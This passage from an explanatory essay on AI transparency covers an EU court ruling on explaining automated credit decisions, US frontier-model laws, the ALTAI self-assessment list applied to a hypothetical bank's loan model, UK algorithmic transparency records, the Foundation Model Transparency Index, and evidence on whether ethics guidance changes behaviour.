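This purpose explains why the Court held that a company can't comply merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. Under the ruling, more disclosure isn't always better. For example, a bank would break the law if it merely sent an applicant all the weights in a neural network.

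The Court referred to complex formulas, so a bank might comply by sending a very short one with a sentence or two of explanation, such as the earlier rule based on income, missed payments and years in a job. But the applicant refused under that rule would find it more useful to hear that she would have passed with an income of 52,000 or without the missed payment. The Court suggested something similar when it said that the Viennese court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, so a counterfactual explanation may be enough.

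It may not be enough by itself. The Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". If the bank mentions only income, the applicant won't learn that her four years in the job also counted, and she can't correct the figure if it should be fourteen. The bank's safest course is to list all three facts and give one or two counterfactuals.

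The words "actually applied" may turn out to be the most demanding part of the ruling, because they amount to a requirement of faithfulness. An explanation tool that attributes a decision to an applicant's postcode when the model used her income would fail, however clear its output. The Court didn't discuss such tools, so it is uncertain how close an approximation has to be. It did hold that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining, which is stricter than the 2019 guidelines. There, the expert group accepted that explanations aren't always possible and that organisations might offer traceability and auditing instead.

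### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. It may withhold some information, but the person should still receive some.

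This takes the decision away from the company, which has an interest in calling information secret. A bank worried that applicants could reconstruct its formula from enough counterfactuals would have to persuade an official that the danger was real. An applicant with one refusal letter is unlikely to be able to reconstruct the formula, so the bank might find it hard to justify telling her nothing.

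It also means an applicant may have to trust someone else's check. The expert's list would have let CK test the agency's account for herself, but the Court didn't say she must have it. She could tell something was wrong only because she was refused despite a very good score. A false explanation that fitted the result would be much harder to notice, and an official would probably look into it only if somebody complained.

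The right is also slow to use, and few people would spend years pursuing a dispute over a €10 phone contract, as CK did. The Court ruled more than five years after the Austrian decision in CK's favour, and it ruled only on how the Viennese court should interpret the law.

### When a loan officer makes the decision

The right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. So an agency can owe an explanation even when another company sends the refusal. The applicant should be covered if the bank's officer only passes on the model's result, but she may not be if the officer really weighs the score against the rest of her file.

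*Article 86* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, helps fill this gap. It lets someone affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects on her or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human was involved in the decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it adds to the GDPR.

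The article covers the decision as well as the output, so the bank would have to explain more than the 29% estimated risk of default. The main elements of a refusal would presumably include the 20% limit the bank's managers chose and anything the officer counted against her.

AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, observes that Article 86 entered the Act with little discussion, after years of argument about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Consumer groups had asked for the new right. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, using credit decisions as an example. BEUC's argument is close to the Court's reasoning about the GDPR, so judges may well interpret the two rights alike, though they don't have to.

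It is hard to say whether an applicant can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act, none of which includes Article 86, so read literally, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. That date comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a page that predates the Omnibus. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that make a system high-risk. A bank could reply that its model won't legally be high-risk until December 2027, and that a model already in use by then is outside the Act unless its design changes. Both replies seem at least arguable, so for now an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR if she can.

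### Transparency about catastrophes

In American laws on the most powerful AI models, transparency means disclosing how developers manage safety risks and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

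SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A wrongly refused loan falls far below this threshold, so a developer could fully comply with SB 53 while a bank used its model to refuse people loans without giving a reason. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

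American and European law both use "transparency" for explaining decisions and for the safety duties of advanced AI developers, so this isn't really a difference between American and European ideas of the term. A company can do one well and neglect the other. American applicants already have a right to the principal reasons for a refusal, under credit law that is decades older than SB 53. The EU has safety duties for the makers of the most advanced models, separate from its duties on explaining decisions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

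The frontier laws let people compare a developer's promises with its conduct. Hawley describes trusting someone as relying on them to meet a commitment, and a published safety framework is a commitment that outsiders can read. But the developer largely writes the framework itself, so it can promise little and keep its word without being very safe.

### Is an acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

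Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the AI Act confuses trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The EU presents the Act as a way to promote trustworthy AI, but the Act sorts systems by risk and requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they conclude that the EU has too simple an idea of trust and oversells what regulation can achieve. People could end up trusting AI systems more or less than is warranted.

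Suppose, for example, that a lending model assesses 1,000 applicants who would repay, 100 of whom live in rural areas. It wrongly refuses 10 of the rural applicants and 10 of the other 900. The overall error rate is 2%, which a supplier might judge acceptable, but the rate is 10% for rural applicants and about 1% for everyone else. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on who is judging. The Act requires suppliers to look for bias, so a careful supplier would notice the gap, but it would also decide how large a gap is tolerable. According to the European Union's amending regulation, biometric systems are the only use listed in Annex III that currently involves outside assessors, so suppliers of credit models assess themselves.

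Defenders of the Act can reply that no law could make anyone trustworthy, but that a minimum standard is still worth having because removing the worst models gives people a better reason to rely on the rest. They can add that lawmakers have to draw a line somewhere, even though trustworthiness comes in degrees. These are good arguments for regulating risk, but they don't justify calling the result trustworthy.

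Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust strengthens the objection, because a supplier's own assessment before the first sale wouldn't alert applicants if the model later got worse. The Act does require providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. But an old model exempt from the Act could be sold as lawfully as one that had met every requirement, and applicants couldn't tell them apart.

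The objection is weaker against the 2019 guidelines that the Act cites, which define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. By that definition, a supplier that meets every requirement of the Act has shown that its model is lawful and perhaps robust. The supplier would still have to show that the model is ethical before advertising it as trustworthy.

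## How have organisations used the guidance, and has it changed what they do?

Organisations have mostly used the guidance to describe their AI systems, by working through checklists, filling in public records and publishing reports on their models. There is much less evidence that it has changed the systems or the decisions people make with them. Companies and public bodies seem to disclose most when an outsider asks detailed questions or a government requires answers.

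### The pilot of the assessment list

The third chapter of the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines contained a list of questions for organisations to assess their own AI systems. From 26 June to 1 December 2019, anyone could try out the list and suggest improvements. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's notice *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The Commission invited everyone who registered to fill in a survey, with separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical people. Participants could also post comments and examples of good practice on the European AI Alliance forum. The expert group also drew on fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies, which could show whether the companies found the list practical but not whether it helped the people their systems judged.

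The website for the High-Level Expert Group on AI's final list, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the criticisms under feasibility, content, structure and the relation to existing rules and best practices. In response, the group shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, let people skip some questions, and separated legal obligations from recommendations. It also used fewer adjectives that are open to interpretation, though the final version still has questions about "adequate" logging and "appropriate" training material.

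That version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), came out on 17 July 2020 as a document and an online tool. Organisations can pick the parts that seem relevant to their system, or add their own. A bank could therefore skip the awkward questions and still truthfully say it had used ALTAI. The group's members also say they don't guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets their requirements.

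### Filling in the list for the loan model

Suppose the bank completes ALTAI for its scoring model. The table shows one question from each part of the section on transparency.

| Part | Question | The bank's answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Can you trace which data the system used for a decision? | Yes, we log every application and the version of the model | Whether the data were right, or included a missed payment that never happened |
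| Explainability | "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" | Yes, loan officers see the main factors behind each score | Whether applicants hear them, and whether the model really used them |
| Communication | Did you tell users about the system's limitations, such as its error rates? | Yes, our manual gives an error rate of 2% | Whether the rate is 10% for rural applicants |

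The wording of the second question matters most to the applicant. ALTAI distinguishes users from "subjects", who are the people affected by decisions. In its introduction to the explainability questions, the expert group writes that affected people must be able to understand decisions, as far as possible. But both of the questions that follow are about users. If that means loan officers, the bank could answer yes to both without telling a single applicant why it refused them. (Elsewhere in the list, the group does ask whether subjects know that a decision is the result of an algorithm.)

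Amugongo and colleagues have a similar worry about compliance in general, noting that explanation techniques can satisfy a regulator and still be unintelligible or irrelevant to the people affected. ALTAI's other explainability question goes some way towards preventing this. It asks whether the organisation continuously surveys users to see if they understand the decisions, so the bank can't truthfully answer yes without asking users.

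Another question is whether the organisation has procedures to stop people from relying on the system too much. The bank might answer that it shows officers an explanation with every score. In some experiments, though, explanations made people more likely to accept bad advice, so the bank's procedure could make the problem worse.

A completed list still shows that somebody at the bank considered the questions, and it gives an auditor statements to check. An auditor who reads that the bank logs every version of its model can ask to see the version that scored a particular applicant last March. But the answers describe the model only as it was when somebody filled in the list.

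### Assessments of real systems

Outsiders can ask harder questions than an organisation asks itself. In Copenhagen, for example, a company developed an AI system that listens to emergency calls and helps dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. The company trained and tested it on recordings of calls from 2014, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. An independent team that included philosophers, social scientists, lawyers and doctors then used a process called Z-Inspection to assess the system against the EU guidelines.

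DataEthics.eu's *How to use the EU’s Trustworthy AI guidelines in practice* explains that the team identified ethical issues and made recommendations. The team did not certify or approve the system. This may disappoint a manager who wants a yes or no, but recommendations are probably more honest than a certificate. A team like this can also raise questions specific to the system, such as whether a model trained on one city's calls from one year works for callers who speak little Danish.

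Self-assessment costs less than an outside assessment. In SHAPES, a research project on technology for healthy ageing, the leaders of selected pilots completed the online ALTAI tool themselves, according to the exchange with reviewers published alongside *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*. Pilot leaders know the technology well but have a reason to want it to look good. The expert group had recommended a team with varied expertise, including legal staff and the front-line staff who will work with the system. At a bank, that would include loan officers, who might know if staff aren't reading the system's manual.

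### Public records in Britain

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish how and why they use algorithmic tools. They fill in a two-tier template, with a plain-language summary for the public and detailed information for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The government published the first version in November 2021 and tested it the following year. The pilots initially produced six reports, from central administrations, police forces and regulators, according to an account on the website of the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. Nearly 100 people from the private sector also attended discussions the government held with suppliers.

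In 2025 the government made the records compulsory for central departments and for arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers. Public bodies had published 125 records by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The government also met an end-of-2025 target to publish a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March that year.

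The target covered only "identified" tools, so a tool that nobody had listed couldn't count as missing. It also left out the public bodies attached to departments. It is hard to say whether 125 is a lot without knowing how many tools the government uses. The public can read about most of them if there are 150, but only an eighth if there are 1,000.

In September 2026, the campaign group Open Rights Group announced a report that calls the British public sector's adoption of AI opaque and unaccountable, and criticises the lack of scrutiny when government buys AI systems (*ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, 2026). MPs from three parties wrote forewords. The complaint can be true even if the government has met its target, because a department could publish an accurate record of a tool after buying it, when the public can no longer influence the purchase.

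The standard doesn't apply to private banks, but its format would suit them. An applicant could read the summary to learn which facts the scoring model uses, and a consumer group could read the technical tier on the applicant's behalf.

### Scoring the developers of large models

Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that companies build into chatbots and other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of these models on 100 indicators. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, and the rest concern the model itself and what happens once people use it. This was the third edition of the Index, and the method has changed between editions.

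| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies' own reports, and six that the Index team compiled | 40.7 | 95 |

IBM scored highest in 2025 and disclosed six items that no other company did. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have.

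The fall from 58 to 40.7 doesn't by itself show that companies became more secretive. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the Index, says in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that it added indicators and made several others stricter. The Index also covered four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores. But the newcomers can't explain the whole drop, because Wan and colleagues list six companies that lost points between the two editions, by an average of 15.5.

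Some companies withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Someone would have to score the 2025 disclosures on the old indicators to work out how much of the overall fall in scores came from secrecy and how much from a harder test.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the Index also partly measures how much effort companies put into it. The three top scorers all wrote their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). But effort alone doesn't determine the score, since Meta also submitted a report and lost 29 points.

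The Index scores developers on what they disclose, so a high score doesn't show that a model is good. A developer that reported very high energy use would score as well on that indicator as one that reported very low use, and IBM's 95 doesn't mean that its models are safer or more accurate than its rivals'. The Index also doesn't test whether readers understand the information or whether it leads them to trust the right models.

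Even detailed disclosures can leave out what a buyer most needs to know. Developers publish many test results but often too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company in the Index adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. A bank would face the same problem if a supplier reported how well its scoring model predicted defaults without saying whether the model was trained on those same loans.

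Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models and found uneven progress. It also warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly involve private disclosure, which may be enough for a regulator but gives no information to someone whose application has been refused.

### Voluntary disclosure

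Some developers also publish information in their own formats. *Building trust in AI*, an article on the OECD's website, gives a favourable account of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which collects information on how the company develops its models, tests their capabilities and safety, and enforces its rules on its platform. Model cards, the technical documents that developers publish with their models, often failed to convey the main points to non-specialists, so Anthropic added a simpler "model report". The two documents are much like the two tiers of the British template.

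Companies also receive overlapping requests for information. For instance, the G7 countries' Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers and the commitments from a summit in Seoul both cover safety evaluation methods, but at different levels of detail. The OECD has created a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code that gives companies a standard structure for their answers, so the answers are easier to compare.

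A company that designs its own hub decides which questions to answer. Anthropic didn't submit a report for the 2025 Index, so the Index team compiled one, and Anthropic finished in the middle group, which averaged 36. But it disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did, as well as some things OpenAI didn't. Running a transparency hub can therefore put a company ahead of a close competitor and still leave many of an outsider's questions unanswered.

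The Index offers some of the better evidence that questions from outsiders can change what companies do. In 2024, when the researchers first asked developers to submit reports, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But the researchers counted only what companies disclosed. A developer could publish its energy use without reducing it, and could stop publishing it a year later, as AI21 Labs did.

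### An experiment with a code of ethics

Guidance could also work by changing how people think about difficult choices. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, most based on dilemmas posted on a programmers' forum.

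Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any of the situations, for students or professionals. In the situation that resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, 43% of professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that cheats a test, compared with 38% of those who hadn't.

This result is discouraging, but it doesn't show that codes have no effect. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a code adds anything to a general reminder. The groups were also small, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter. In a situation about collecting users' data, 28% of the students who saw the code chose a particular option, compared with 44% of those who didn't. A real effect of that size would matter, but this gap may well be chance, since it is one of the largest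 among 22 comparisons. McNamara and colleagues also cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

Knowing about a scandal seemed to matter more. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may make better decisions if they connect them with the consequences of similar decisions in the news. Nobody assigned the students to hear about the case, so those who knew of it may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, a bank could cheaply try telling its analysts about a lender whose model discriminated, instead of sending them more principles.

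Participants in the experiment also had no manager to answer to, no form to complete and no auditor who might read it, though these are part of how guidance reaches people at work. Someone who ignores guidance on a screen may behave differently when they have to sign a statement that they tested a model for bias.

### Is "trustworthy AI" an empty label?

Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, offer a political explanation for why guidance can be popular without being clear. They call "trustworthy AI" an empty signifier, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word whose meaning is open enough to unite groups that want different things. They compare it to "sustainability", which can appeal to people who want green growth and to people who want the economy to shrink.

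Some critics read the EU guidelines' three requirements, that AI be lawful, ethical and robust, as representing legal experts, ethicists and industry respectively. They don't think the label "trustworthy AI" is nonsense, because it brought these groups into a common project of regulation, but they argue that industry came to dominate that project. In their view, ethicists can then either give industry's plans their approval or accept that the conflict is political and fight it.

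The argument fits lending quite well. A bank and a consumer group could both campaign for trustworthy credit scoring, the bank to reduce defaults and the consumer group to reduce wrongful refusals. But Stamboliev and Christiaens analyse what the guidelines say, not what companies did after reading them. They also treat ethics and industry as separate camps, which they admit is a simplification. And the label becomes less empty as people turn it into specific questions, such as whether the bank kept a log, which either side can check even though they may disagree about what trustworthy means.

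### Effects through law and purchasing

Defenders of guidance can still argue that it doesn't have to change its readers to have an effect, because it can supply wording for laws, standards and contracts that bind people who have never heard of it. The AI Act took up parts of the expert group's guidelines, and Wan and colleagues report that their first Index contributed to the Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models. *Building trust in AI* makes a similar case for voluntary disclosure, pointing out that the GDPR was partly shaped by privacy tools that companies had adopted before they were required to.

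The British records may be the clearest example of an obligation changing what organisations do. The government first issued the template as guidance and later made it mandatory, and the number of records grew from the first six to 125. Some of that growth might have happened without the obligation as departments got used to the template, but few of them would have had much reason to hurry.

This reply is persuasive about disclosure, though lawmakers might have required some disclosure without the guidance, as they did in American credit law. A law based on the guidance can also have the same weaknesses. For example, if a law required the bank to complete ALTAI, the bank could comply and still explain its decisions only to its own staff.

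Purchasing could have a more direct effect on the systems. The expert group meant ALTAI partly for organisations that buy AI, and suggested that procurement officers help to answer it. It is unclear how many buyers or research funders insist on this. A bank that relies on a supplier's assurances could ask for the supplier's ALTAI answers and supporting evidence before it signs a contract. A supplier that lost a sale because it couldn't give its system's error rate for rural applicants would have a good reason to measure it.
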